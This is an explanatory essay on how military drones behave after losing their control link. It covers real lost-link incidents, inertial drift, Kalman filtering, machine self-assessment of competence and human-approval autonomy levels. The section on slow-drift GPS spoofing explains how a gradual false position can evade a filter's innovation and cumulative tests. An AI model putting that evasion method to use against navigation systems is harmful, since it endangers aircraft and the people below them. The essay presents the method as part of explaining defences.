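On 13 September 2009 a Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan stopped responding to its crew. US Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009) reported that it stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace, so a manned US aircraft brought it down in a remote northern area, where it hit a mountainside. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2010) reported that the Reaper had been heading for Tajikistan and that an F-15E fighter shot it down with a missile. The magazine also cited a New York Times account, based on leaked Pentagon documents, that the fighter took off from Bagram as a last resort after repeated attempts to regain control.

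The Air Force gave no cause in its early statements. It said the crew had lost "positive control", which Harwood, in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*, explains as the ability to connect to the aircraft and send it commands. The statements didn't say whether the Reaper's emergency mission failed to start or contained a bad route.

On 2 August 2010 a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its link about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. It was supposed to return to base, but it flew north-northwest into restricted airspace around Washington. It flew 23 miles, according to a Navy captain, Tim Dunigan, quoted in The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010). It was still about 40 miles from Washington, according to a Navy spokesman in NBC4 Washington's *Rogue Navy Aircraft Entered Restricted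 Air Space*.

The Fire Scout's automatic return "did not happen as planned", a Navy spokesman said in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. The operators regained control by switching to another ground station, which took about 30 minutes according to IEEE Spectrum's *Fighters Nearly Sent to Intercept Runaway Drone That Veered Off Course*. The Navy blamed a software fault, but accounts differ on what the fault did. FlightGlobal reports that it stopped the helicopter from following its programming after the link failed, while IEEE Spectrum reports that it caused the loss of control itself. The Register adds that a user's action contributed.

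The third drone, a US Army RQ-7B Shadow, flew much farther. It lost contact soon after launching from Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona on 31 January 2017. The Army searched nearby and concluded that it had probably disintegrated. On 9 February a hiker found it in a tree near Evergreen, Colorado, west of Denver, with a wing missing. It had flown about 630 miles (1,010 km), although its ground station's link reaches only 77 miles, according to Stars and Stripes' *Questions hover over Army drone's 630-mile odyssey across western US*.

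Radar followed the Shadow for about 400 miles in five hours and ten minutes, an average of 77 mph. At that speed the remaining 232 miles would have taken another three hours. The total of a little over eight hours is close to the aircraft's nine-hour endurance, so it may well have flown until its fuel was nearly gone.

The Shadow's software can send it back to its launch point after a lost link, but this time it didn't. The Army declined for weeks to explain why, pending an investigation. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on unmanned systems policy, told Stars and Stripes that the drone had probably "just kept flying on the heading" it last had. The radar track only partly fits this explanation, because the drone flew east into New Mexico and then turned sharply north.

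Some Predators that lost their links never returned. One lost its return link on 13 May 2009, and searchers never found it, according to the US Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009). Another vanished on 4 September 2017, 16 hours into a mission. It should have flown its emergency mission, but neither radar controllers nor a nearby fighter could confirm it was on that route, according to the US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report, MQ-1B, T/N 05-03143*. The investigators couldn't determine why it lost its link.

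These cases can't show how often return rules fail, because accident boards investigate lost aircraft, not the ones that came back. Scharre pointed out that losing a link is not unusual and that designers plan for it.

### A Reaper that followed an outdated plan

In another accident, the rule worked as designed but the aircraft still crashed. The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation, MQ-9A, T/N 12-4175* describes a Reaper flight on 6 May 2017 in the area of the US military's Middle East command. A distant crew flew the aircraft by satellite, then handed it to a local crew that was to land it by direct radio.

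The local pilot tried to send the aircraft a new emergency mission suited to the airfield. His display briefly showed that the mission was transmitting, but the aircraft never received it. He later changed the mission's altitude and starting point, and the investigators found no evidence that he sent it again. The crew also switched off the aircraft's satellite modem, which was common practice but meant that the distant crew couldn't take back control.

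About twenty minutes after the handover, another Reaper, which was on the ground and transmitting at high power, drowned out the downlink. The local crew could no longer see what their aircraft was doing. They followed the emergency checklist and cut the uplink so that the aircraft would start its emergency mission and come back.

The Reaper started the only plan it had, which came from the distant crew. As the aircraft flew towards the airfield, that crew had moved the plan's starting point forward without deleting the waypoints already behind it. The plan therefore sent the Reaper far back into the mission area. As was standard practice, the first few waypoints also kept its direct-radio downlink transmitters off, so the local crew couldn't restore the picture.

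Radar and another Reaper's camera tracked the aircraft as it flew away. It didn't have enough fuel for the whole route, and it crashed two hours and 13 minutes after the crew lost the downlink. The manufacturer analyzed the flight data and found no malfunction in the aircraft. The investigators blamed the interference and the failure to send the new plan, and named the modem practice and the undeleted waypoints as contributing factors.

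No enemy took part, and most of what the crews did was routine. Before turning away from the airfield, the Reaper could in principle have compared its fuel with the length of the stored route. PX4's distance-aware rule makes a similar comparison for batteries, but it doesn't work when the return follows a stored mission, because the software doesn't estimate how long such a route takes. A drone with that setting could therefore also start a route without enough power to finish it.

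### What a fixed rule assumes

A return rule works only if the vehicle knows where it is. PX4's return needs a valid global position and a recorded home position. Without them the drone tries to land where it is, and with no position estimate it just descends. An aeroplane first circles at a constant bank angle for a set time, in case it can recover its position. It circles relative to the air, so a 10 m/s wind would carry it 3 km in five minutes.

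If the GPS signal is false, the drone still tries to return but flies to the wrong place, as in Iran's disputed account of the RQ-170. PX4 can detect a disagreement between two satellite receivers, but by default it only sends a warning, which doesn't help when nobody is receiving the drone's messages.

The rule also depends on a safe route home. Flying home is often a good response to jamming, since it usually takes the drone towards its own transmitter and away from the jammer. But the operator chose the route and altitude before or during the flight, and air defences may have moved since. The September 2009 Reaper posed a political danger because its course led into another country's airspace.

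Finally, the rule assumes that only the radio link has failed. A Predator lost its link on 21 August 2017 most likely because the aircraft's primary control module failed, according to Air Combat Command. Such a fault could also stop the aircraft from returning. A healthy drone under jamming might safely fly for hours, but a failing one may need to come down at once, away from people. A simple timeout triggers the same action for both. Engineers can make the fallback depend on the vehicle's condition, but the vehicle then has to assess that condition itself.

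Jamming undermines these assumptions at the same time. A site worth defending may have jammers for both datalinks and GPS, along with the air defences that make the route dangerous. Jamming also cuts off the telemetry that would have shown the crew that an engine was failing.

A designer who treats link loss and GPS loss as independent will therefore underestimate the risk of losing both. Suppose a drone loses its link on one flight in 100 and GPS on one flight in 100. If the causes are unrelated, it loses both on one flight in 10,000. If half of the link losses come from jammers that also block GPS, it loses both on at least one flight in 200. GPS is then missing on about half of the flights that trigger the return rule, rather than 1 per cent of them. A test in which the operator switches off the transmitter would show only that the rule works when GPS is available.

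## How a vehicle tracks its own position error

A drone that loses both GPS and its link needs another source of position to follow its return rule. Every alternative drifts or fails somewhere, so navigation engineers have long made the software estimate its own error. This is the oldest and best-understood case of a machine estimating its own reliability. The software computes a position and how far off it may be, and checks whether each new sensor reading is believable.

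### Why inertial navigation drifts

An inertial navigation system uses only sensors inside the vehicle, so an enemy can't jam it. Gyroscopes measure how fast the vehicle rotates, and accelerometers measure its acceleration. The software adds up the rotations to track which way the vehicle is pointing. It then removes the effect of gravity from the measured accelerations, adds them up to get velocity, and adds up the velocities to get position.

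The same sums accumulate errors. Suppose an accelerometer has an uncorrected bias $b$, a constant offset in its readings. The velocity error after time $t$ is $bt$, and the position error is roughly

$$\Delta x \approx \tfrac{1}{2} b t^2$$

An accelerometer bias of about 0.0098 m/s², one thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, causes a position error of about 18 m after one minute and about 1.8 km after ten.

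This approximation covers only one source of error. Gyroscope errors are less direct but more dangerous, according to the USAF Test Pilot School's *Block 2 — Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation*, part of a 2026 course for US military test pilots. If the software uses a slightly wrong value for the vehicle's tilt, it counts part of gravity as horizontal acceleration. A tilt error of 0.06 degrees causes as much position error as the bias above. If a gyroscope drifts steadily by one degree an hour, the tilt error keeps growing and the position error rises with the cube of time, from under 2 m after one minute to about 1.7 km after ten. The approximation also leaves out random noise and any error in the starting position, speed or heading. Woodman (2007), in *An introduction to inertial navigation*, reported an average error of over 150 m after 60 seconds with a small, cheap unit.

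Over long flights, the formula overstates the effect of a constant bias. As the computed position moves around the curved Earth, the direction the software treats as "down" changes, which gradually cancels the false acceleration. The position error therefore oscillates with a period of 84.4 minutes, known as the Schuler period. With a bias of one thousandth of $g$, the error would stay below about 13 km, whereas the formula gives 126 km after one full period. Gyroscope errors still add a drift to this oscillation.

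A drone returning home usually flies for less time than that. If it is 20 km away and needs 17 minutes to get back, the same bias alone would put it more than 4 km off on arrival.

### Getting a fix without GPS

To stop the drift, the vehicle occasionally needs an outside measurement of its position, called a fix. *GNSS-Denied Architecture for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Train García, de Frutos Carro and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to get a fix or to slow the drift between fixes. (GNSS is the general term for GPS and its foreign counterparts.) Most of the paper's writers are engineers at UAV Navigation, a Spanish company that sells such systems.

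Terrain matching, which cruise missiles have long used, compares the shape of the ground with a stored elevation map. A radar altimeter measures the height above ground along the flight path, and the software searches the map for a stretch with the same rises and dips. The method fails over water and plains, where all stretches look alike. Very rough ground can also cause trouble by scattering the radar's reflections.

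Visual odometry estimates speed by tracking how features on the ground move from one camera frame to the next. Its position error is about 1 per cent of the distance travelled, so the 20 km trip home would end about 200 m off. It needs enough light and visible detail, so it may not work at night or over smooth water or fresh snow.

Image matching gives an actual position by comparing the camera's view with stored satellite pictures. Differences in lighting, season or viewing angle can make it fail, and so can featureless areas such as desert or open sea. The ground may also have changed since the satellite passed over, a particular problem in a war that destroys buildings. Train García and colleagues reduce the lighting problem with a model trained on thermal as well as daylight images, which helps at night. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments*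 (2026) describes a system that matches the outlines of buildings to a map. Outlines should change less with the seasons than colours do, but the method only works where there are buildings.

A drone can also photograph the ground on its way out, while GPS still works, and match those pictures to the ground below on the way back. According to Train García and colleagues, this works only between half and twice the height at which the drone took the pictures. If a drone took its pictures at 100 m and a lost-link rule then sent it up to 300 m to regain contact, it could not use them to get home.

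### Results in flight

In 2025, SPRIN-D, Germany's agency for disruptive innovation, held a competition at an airbase in Bavaria in which drones had to follow a 9 km course below 25 m without satellite navigation. Satellite pictures are a poor guide at that height because a drone sees walls and tree trunks instead of roofs and treetops. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning drone, which used a laser scanner to find tall objects and matched them to a public height map.

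It made six competition flights of about 0.9 to 1.4 km. The typical position error (root mean square) was 6 to 11 m with matching, compared with 8 to 53 m for camera and inertial tracking alone. Matching helped most on a 1,256 m flight through forest, where it cut the error from 53 m to 7 m. On two other flights, the error was larger with matching than without it, by 1 m and 2 m. The team had to reconstruct the true path from camera and laser footage, with an accuracy of 0 to 5 m, so those two differences mean little.

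No flight covered the full 9 km, and the longest ended with a low battery. Still, only three of the nine teams flew more than 100 m autonomously. The test was hard, but it suggests that flying small drones low without GPS was far from routine in 2025.

Larger aircraft flying at greater heights can cover longer distances more easily. In *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS* (2025), Muradoğlu, Johnsson and colleagues tested a navigation system on a crewed Cessna. Their employer, the Australian company Q-CTRL, made the system, which measures small local variations in the Earth's magnetic field caused by the rocks below and matches them to survey maps. It works at night and in bad weather.

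After a 365 km flight, the magnetic system was off by 515 m, compared with 19.3 km for a high-grade inertial system that also received airspeed. The paper's headline figure of 22 m comes from a run that also used three-dimensional velocity data, which the paper doesn't treat as complete GPS denial. At 15,000 to 19,000 feet (4,600 to 5,800 m), the error was about 2 km after 300 km. Public magnetic maps are coarse and cover little of the ocean. The trials also did not include the violent manoeuvres of a military aircraft.

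A drone with a position error of 515 m might get within sight of its airfield, but that error is far too large for landing. The acceptable error depends on the task, so the vehicle needs to estimate how large its error is.

### The filter's estimate of its own error

Most navigation software uses a Kalman filter to combine sensor readings. The filter alternates between two steps. In the prediction step, it uses the inertial sensors to move its position estimate forward and increases the estimate's uncertainty, because errors grow over time. In the update step, it shifts the estimate towards a new position fix and reduces the uncertainty.

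Suppose the filter predicts the drone's east-west position with a standard deviation (a measure of typical error) of 8 m, and a GPS reading has one of 6 m. The filter gives the reading a weight of

$$K = \frac{8^2}{8^2 + 6^2} = 0.64$$

If GPS puts the drone 10 m east of the predicted position, the filter moves its estimate 6.4 m east. The new standard deviation is 4.8 m, smaller than that of either the prediction or GPS alone. A real navigation filter does this for many quantities, including speed, tilt and the sensors' biases. The typical number is 12 to 20, according to the USAF Test Pilot School's *Block 5 — Multi-State Kalman Filter for Navigation*. Because the filter estimates the sensors' biases while GPS works, it can subtract much of them after GPS is lost.

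The new uncertainty would be 4.8 m whether GPS put the drone 1 m or 100 m from the prediction. A basic Kalman filter computes its uncertainty from the expected errors its designers specified, rather than from the errors it actually makes, so the figure is only as good as those assumptions. The assumptions can be very good for inertial sensors, because engineers can leave a unit motionless on a bench for about six hours and record its output, where any movement is sensor error.

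Camera fixes are harder to describe in this way because a match may be excellent in one frame and badly wrong in the next. *NGPS* (2026) presents a drone system that scores the quality of each match to a satellite image and gives poor matches less weight in its filter. This cut the error by 11 per cent compared with treating all matches as equally reliable, and the system had an error of 2.94 m over five test sequences.

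A match can also fit two places equally well. A Kalman filter describes the drone's position by one centre and a spread around it, so it can't represent "either this farmhouse or the one 300 m away". Werner and colleagues instead used a particle filter, which tracks many possible positions at once. These positions often formed several separate clusters, and the software took the centre of the largest one. That cluster may be the wrong one, but the software keeps the others, so later evidence can correct the mistake. In one test the filter started 32 m from the drone's true position and reduced the error to about 4 m after the drone had seen some trees.

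### Testing a reading against the prediction

Before it uses a GPS reading, a filter can check whether the reading is plausible. The gap between the measured and the predicted value is called the innovation. Its expected spread combines the uncertainty of the prediction with that of the sensor. In the example, this is $\sqrt{8^2 + 6^2} = 10$ m in the east-west direction. Suppose the north-south figures are 3 m for the prediction and 4 m for GPS, which gives 5 m. If the errors in the two directions are independent, the test statistic is

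$$D^2 = \left(\frac{\text{gap east}}{10}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\text{gap north}}{5}\right)^2$$

When everything works as assumed, the chance that $D^2$ exceeds a threshold $\gamma$ in two dimensions is $e^{-\gamma/2}$, so 95 per cent of readings have a $D^2$ below 5.99.

A reading 15 m east and 5 m north of the prediction gives $D^2 = 2.25 + 1 = 3.25$, and the filter accepts it. A reading 5 m east and 15 m north gives $D^2 = 0.25 + 9 = 9.25$, and the filter flags it. Both are about 16 m from the prediction, but the filter's estimate of the drone's position had less uncertainty north-south than east-west, so a gap of the same size adds more to $D^2$ in the north-south direction.

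The threshold also flags one healthy reading in 20, or about three false alarms a minute at one reading a second. A threshold of 13.8 would reduce false alarms to one in 1,000 readings, but it would accept the suspicious reading above. Real conditions make the choice harder. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which innovations reliably revealed strong spoofing on three phones, but also rose when signals were weak or bounced off buildings.

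The test catches sudden jumps well. At Jammertest 2025, an event where organisers transmit real interference, Train García and colleagues flew a 10 kg drone through five minutes of jamming, followed by false signals that gave a fixed position. The software detected the spoofing, stopped using GPS and kept the drone on its route by matching camera images to stored ones. However, a fixed false position is easy to detect while the drone is moving.

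### Why a slow drift can pass

A spoofer can instead move the false position slowly away from the true one, as the University of Texas team did. The filter accepts each slightly false reading and shifts its estimate towards it, so the next prediction starts from a slightly wrong position. The gap between prediction and reading stays small because the prediction moves along with the spoofing.

Suppose the false position moves 1 m east with each reading, and the filter gives each reading the weight of 0.64 from the example. The gap settles at $1/0.64$, or about 1.6 m, which adds only 0.02 to $D^2$. After 300 readings, the drone's estimate is about 300 m from its true position, but the filter still reports a standard deviation of 4.8 m. The USAF Test Pilot School's *Block 8 — Fault Detection, Integrity, and HMI* describes a filter in this state as "confidently wrong". A real filter also estimates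 speed and sensor biases, so it may adjust one of those estimates to fit the drift and follow the false position even more closely.

Adding up $D^2$ over many readings makes the test more sensitive. In a simulation that accompanies the USAF Test Pilot School's *Fault Detection*, the measured distance to one satellite drifts away from the truth. The test on single readings catches a drift of 10 m/s almost immediately but is unreliable throughout when the drift is 0.5 m/s. Only the sum over a longer window detects the slower drift reliably. But detection takes time. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) notes that one earlier method took 15 seconds to detect a fairly obvious drift of 5 m/s, by which time the false position would have moved 75 m. Another method, using low-cost inertial sensors, took three minutes.

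A spoofer who drifts the position slowly can also evade the test based on the sum. In the example, the drift adds about 0.7 to the sum over 30 readings. The sum averages 60 when GPS is healthy and must exceed 79 to raise the alarm at the same 95 per cent level.

Engineers can also run several filters in parallel, each ignoring one sensor or satellite. If one source is false, the filter that ignores it is unaffected. Together the filters can be used to compute a protection level, a wider error bound that should hold even when one sensor is faulty. This works well against a single bad satellite. A spoofer who imitates all the satellites corrupts every filter except the one that ignores GPS altogether. If that filter has only inertial sensors, its uncertainty soon grows to hundreds of metres or more, and it can't rule out a false position 300 m away. An image match accurate to 10 m could, because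 its error doesn't grow with time. The best defence against slow spoofing is therefore probably a second source of absolute position.

### From position to the whole task

Much of this method could also help a drone determine whether it can still do its task. Software can predict how much fuel the engine should burn or how quickly the aircraft should respond to its controls, and raise an alarm when the measurements differ by more than the expected spread. The designer faces the same choice between false alarms and late ones. A fault that develops slowly can go undetected if the software keeps adjusting its predictions to match the measurements.

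Unlike position tracking, object recognition has no known error model. Engineers can use physics to calculate how a gyroscope's drift turns into position error, and they can measure the drift in a bench test. They have no equation for the chance that image-recognition software will mistake a truck for a missile launcher in fog, or when someone has covered the truck with branches. They can measure error rates on test images, but those rates may not hold for kinds of vehicle or weather missing from those images.

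The innovation test also needs a measurement to compare with the prediction. A drone that has misjudged its position by 300 m may still detect the error when a landmark doesn't appear where expected. If it has misidentified a truck, it may get no later reading that reveals the mistake, especially once it has lost contact with the analyst who would have questioned the truck's shape.

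## How a machine can judge its own competence

Engineers know in some detail how a gyroscope goes wrong, so a cut-off drone can estimate its position error fairly well. Estimating whether it can finish its task is harder, because the drone must separately judge whether it is working properly, whether conditions are inside its operating envelope, and whether the task will succeed from its current situation.

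A drone with a broken camera may still be able to carry blood to a field hospital. Another drone, with no faults and in weather its makers tested, may fail because a headwind has drained its battery. Software that checks only for faults and untested conditions, and not whether the drone can finish its mission, might bring the first drone home unnecessarily and let the second fly on until it crashes.

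### Is the vehicle healthy?

Health-monitoring software tests readings from the vehicle's own parts much as a navigation filter tests a GPS reading. Suppose a motor normally draws 10 amps in a hover, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A reading of 12 amps is four standard deviations above normal and could mean a damaged propeller or a failing bearing.

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reviews several systems that help machines judge their own competence. One tracks a mobile robot's "vitals", physical signals whose level of disorder changes when performance may be about to drop. Another lets an underwater vehicle diagnose its own faults and reconfigure itself during long missions with little human help.

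*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) points out that a health reading describes a machine's condition only at one moment. It can show that something is getting worse, but not whether this will affect the task. The motor drawing 12 amps may last another five minutes, which is enough if home is three minutes away.

### Are conditions inside the operating envelope?

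Designers can list the conditions their software depends on, such as wind below 12 m/s and a clear view of the ground, and have the vehicle check each one in flight. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, by Cao, Gautam and colleagues, presents a method that turns such checks into an estimated chance of success.

Israelsen and colleagues object that a sophisticated system rests on a huge number of assumptions, so checking them all could take more computing than the task itself. Designers also can't know beforehand which assumptions will matter. And a broken assumption may only lower the odds of success, since a drone in a 13 m/s wind will often get home anyway.

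Nobody can write a complete list of the conditions in which image-recognition software works, because the software learned from examples. Its operating envelope is roughly the range of those examples. Engineers can instead have the software reduce each new image to a short set of numbers and measure how far these are from the numbers for the training images.

*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes a system of this kind by the defence company BAE Systems. It monitors a neural network that estimates the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car. The team generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them. The monitoring software then learned which conditions went with good and bad performance. It could warn, for example, that darkness might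 make the network get the distance to an embankment wrong.

The BAE system also checks how the network is processing the image. Different conditions tend to produce different patterns of activity inside the network. If the image is dark but the pattern normally appears only in sunshine, the network is probably processing the image wrongly.

Both checks compare a drone's inputs with its training data, which can reveal that the drone is in unfamiliar conditions. But they may flag a harmless image, such as a familiar road under a strangely coloured sky, and they can't reveal a deception that looks familiar, such as a decoy missile launcher that looks just like the launchers in the training images.

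### Will the task succeed from here?

A machine can predict the outcome of a task by simulating it many times. A group centred on the University of Colorado developed this approach, called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, in papers including *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018). It suits machines that plan with a Markov decision process. This model lists the machine's possible situations, the actions available in each, the chance that an action leads to each next situation, and the rewards along the way.

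Israelsen and colleagues use the running example of a driverless doughnut truck that must reach its customer before a motorcycle gang catches it. The software repeatedly simulates the delivery, with the truck following its plan and the gang moving at random. It then compares the results with a standard that a person has set, such as a minimum total reward.

The comparison produces a score between −1 and 1. In its simplest form, this is

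$$I_O = \frac{G - S}{G + S}$$

where $G$ is the average gain above the standard and $S$ is the average shortfall below it, both taken over all the simulated runs.

Suppose a drone simulates its flight home 100 times, and the standard is to arrive before the battery runs out. In 80 runs it lands with ten minutes of battery left, and in the other 20 the battery runs out 20 minutes from home. Then $G = 0.8 \times 10 = 8$ and $S = 0.2 \times 20 = 4$, which gives a score of 0.33. If the battery ran out only two minutes from home in those 20 runs, $S$ would be 0.4 and the score would rise to 0.90, even though the drone would still crash in all 20.

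This weighting suits a delivery that may arrive slightly late, but not a battery that runs out in flight. Israelsen and colleagues also describe a version that uses only the odds of success, here 80 to 20, and works for outcomes that are simply good or bad.

The outcome score is one of the five "factors" in the method's name. A second factor measures the quality of the plan. An onboard computer may have time to make only a rough plan, so the software compares that plan's results with those expected from a more thorough planner that engineers ran beforehand on similar tasks. The other three factors would cover how well the model matches reality, whether the machine's goals match its user's intentions, and how the machine performed on earlier tasks. Israelsen and colleagues discuss how engineers might calculate these three but leave most of that work for later.

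The factors depend on one another. If the planner hasn't finished its search, the simulated truck may fail because its plan is poor, but the outcome score alone would suggest that the road network is too difficult. If the model is wrong, every score computed from it is suspect.

Running more simulations reduces the random error in an estimated success rate, but it doesn't correct errors in the model. With 100 runs and a success rate of 80 per cent, the random error is typically 4 percentage points. Ten thousand runs would cut this to 0.4 points, but the estimate would still be wrong if the model left out the headwind.

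A better model would include uncertainty about its own accuracy. *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty from chance events, such as gusts, from uncertainty about the model itself. Both kinds compound over a long task. On two test problems, a learned model that accounted for both produced calibrated estimates of the final outcome.

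*A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance* (2022) uses simulation to find where a robot is most likely to fail in a task, as well as its chance of success. A cut-off drone might use this information to complete the safe part of its task and stop before the risky part.

### Updating the estimate during the task

An estimate made before take-off soon goes out of date, but repeating all the simulations every second would take a lot of computing. Conlon and colleagues therefore repeat them only when something unexpected happens. They measure how unexpected an observation is with the surprise index, the total probability, according to the model, of all observations less likely than the one the machine has just made.

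Suppose the model gives these probabilities for the number of craters a ground robot will see at its next position.

| Craters in view | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

If the robot sees two craters, the less likely observations are three and four, so the index is 0.10. If it sees three, the index is 0.03. Conlon and colleagues set the limit at 0.05, so three craters would trigger a new round of simulations and two would not.

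The test used a simulated robot that had to deliver cargo to one of three places on a 50-by-50 grid. Craters damaged the robot, and patches of dust made it stray off course. One version of the robot chose its destination at random, a second assessed all three destinations once at the start, and a third also reassessed them when something unexpected happened. Each version attempted 100 deliveries with fixed obstacles and 100 in which the obstacles moved after ten steps without the robot being told.

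In the unchanging world, the two self-assessing versions did equally well, and both completed significantly more deliveries than the random one. In the changing world, the version that reassessed beat both others. Its confidence rose when the team removed obstacles and fell when the team added them.

This experiment is closer to the situation of a cut-off drone than most work on self-assessment, because the robot acted on its own estimate without asking anybody. But the test was lenient, because the robot's internal model copied the simulated world's rules of movement exactly, so the robot could be wrong only about where the obstacles were. A real drone would also be wrong about the wind, its own damage and the enemy. The robot could switch to another destination but had no option to give up.

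### Is the estimate right?

A machine can misjudge its own competence. Israelsen and colleagues compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who are bad at something overrate their ability at it. The machine bases its self-assessment largely on the same model it uses to plan, so an error in that model can make both the plan and the self-assessment wrong.

Engineers need real outcomes to detect errors in a machine's estimates of its own success, and they often score the estimates against those outcomes with the Brier score. For each task, they subtract the result (1 for success, 0 for failure) from the estimated probability of success. They then square the differences and average the squares over all the tasks, so a perfect score is 0.

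Suppose a drone's software estimates a 0.85 chance of success for every mission, but only 70 per cent of them succeed. Its Brier score is

$$0.7 \times (1 - 0.85)^2 + 0.3 \times (0 - 0.85)^2 \approx 0.23$$

An estimate of 0.70 would have scored 0.21. Even this small gap can be enough to reverse the decision to continue. The Brier score also doesn't measure how good the drone is at its task, since a drone that always predicts failure and always fails gets a perfect score.

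It can take many flights to expose overconfidence. In 20 missions, the drone above would succeed about 14 times rather than the predicted 17. But a drone whose true success rate was 85 per cent would also have 14 or fewer successes about one time in 15. Twenty missions in ordinary weather are also weak evidence of the drone's success rate under jamming.

A second layer of software can estimate whether a machine's first estimate of its own competence is right. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) proposes this for assumption-alignment tracking. The second layer may catch conditions in which the first estimate is usually wrong, but somebody has to test it against real outcomes too.

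### When to continue

Even a perfect estimate of success doesn't settle whether the drone should carry on. That also depends on what is at stake. Let $p$ be the probability of success, $V$ the value of success, $L$ the loss from failure and $F$ the value of falling back, for example by returning to base. Continuing is better on average if

$$pV - (1 - p)L > F$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{F + L}{V + L}$$

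Suppose success is worth 10, failure is worth −40 because the drone is expensive, and falling back is worth −2 because it wastes fuel and a sortie. The drone should then continue only if its probability of success is above $(-2 + 40)/(10 + 40) = 0.76$.

If the software estimates a 0.85 chance of success, the drone continues, with an apparent expected value of $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 40 = 2.5$. But if the true chance is 0.70, the expected value is $0.70 \times 10 - 0.30 \times 40 = -5$. Turning back would have given −2, so overconfidence lowers the expected score by 3 points per mission.

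Too little confidence can do even more harm. If the software estimates 0.70 when the true figure is 0.85, the drone turns back and scores −2 when continuing was worth 2.5, a loss of 4.5. An enemy could exploit this by making conditions look worse than they are, just as it can use jamming to trigger a simple return rule. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making every machine cautious.

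The threshold varies widely with the mission.

| Mission | $V$ | $L$ | $F$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10 | 40 | −2 | 0.76 |
| The way home is dangerous too | 10 | 40 | −20 | 0.40 |
| A cheap one-way drone that fails harmlessly | 10 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Failure may mean hitting the wrong target | 10 | 400 | −2 | 0.97 |

The cheap drone should always continue, so it gains nothing from estimating its competence. This supports the view that a cut-off machine may need autonomy but not self-assessment. The last row shows the opposite case. To be 95 per cent sure that the drone's success rate exceeds 0.97, testers would need about 100 trials under those conditions with no failures.

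### What a second opinion is worth

The same figures can show what the drone loses when it loses contact with its operator. Suppose that 70 out of 100 missions would succeed. The overconfident software gives each a 0.85 chance of success and flies them all, for an average of −5. Correcting its estimate to 0.70 for every mission would make the drone turn back every time, for an average of −2.

Suppose the drone is still in contact with a crew that reviews each case. The crew stops 24 of the 30 missions that would fail, and wrongly stops 7 of the 70 that would succeed. The 63 successes add 630, the 6 failures subtract 240 and the 31 returns subtract 62. The total is 328, or about 3.3 per mission.

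The crew's second opinion therefore gains the overconfident drone about 8.3 points per mission, compared with 3 from correcting its average estimate. The crew's opinion adds more because they can tell some of the good missions from the bad ones.

The operators have to be reasonably good at stopping failures. If they stopped only 10 of the 30, the average would fall to about −2, no better than always turning back. General Hostage's complaint about the operators' "soda straw" view suggests that some crews might not do much better than that.

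Self-assessment can recover more of the loss if its estimates are right on average and also distinguish good missions from bad ones. Suppose the software correctly gives 60 of the missions a 0.9 chance of success and the other 40 a 0.4 chance. The drone flies the first group and turns back in the second, for an average of 2.2. This recovers most of what the crew contributed. Telling good missions from bad is hard in the cases that matter most, because software that mistakes a truck for a missile launcher may be as confident about the truck as about a real launcher.

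### Machines that ask for help

Much research on competence assumes that a person is available when the machine is unsure. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes machines that learn from people how much they may do alone. The machine chooses both an action and one of four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level a person performs the action, at the next the machine must get approval first, at the third a person watches and can take over, and at the highest the machine acts unsupervised.

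At first, people restrict the machine to low levels of autonomy in risky situations. It records when they approve, refuse or take over, and learns which level is most efficient overall, counting their time. It must get permission before trying a level they haven't yet allowed.

Basich and colleagues tested this on a simulated delivery robot that had to cross roads and open doors on a campus. In its first attempt, the robot took 41.7 per cent of its actions unsupervised and asked for approval for 45.8 per cent. By attempt 150, it took 87.5 per cent unsupervised and no longer asked for approval. It needed about 275 pieces of human feedback to reach nearly the best choice of autonomy levels on its route when it repeated one delivery, and about 375 when it made random deliveries across the campus.

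The remaining 12.5 per cent of actions still needed a person to perform them, so if the robot lost its link, it could not carry them out and might be stuck at a door. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) defines such systems as never acting at a forbidden level, so they need another plan if every permitted level requires a person.

Basich and colleagues define "competence" unusually, as the most efficient level of autonomy given how the human responds. A capable robot with a distrustful supervisor therefore has low competence, and a supervisor who trusts it too much can let it act alone where it shouldn't. A military could still use the method before a mission. The robot could learn in training where people let it act alone, then follow those permissions after losing contact. The permissions would give it little guidance in situations that nobody had seen in training.

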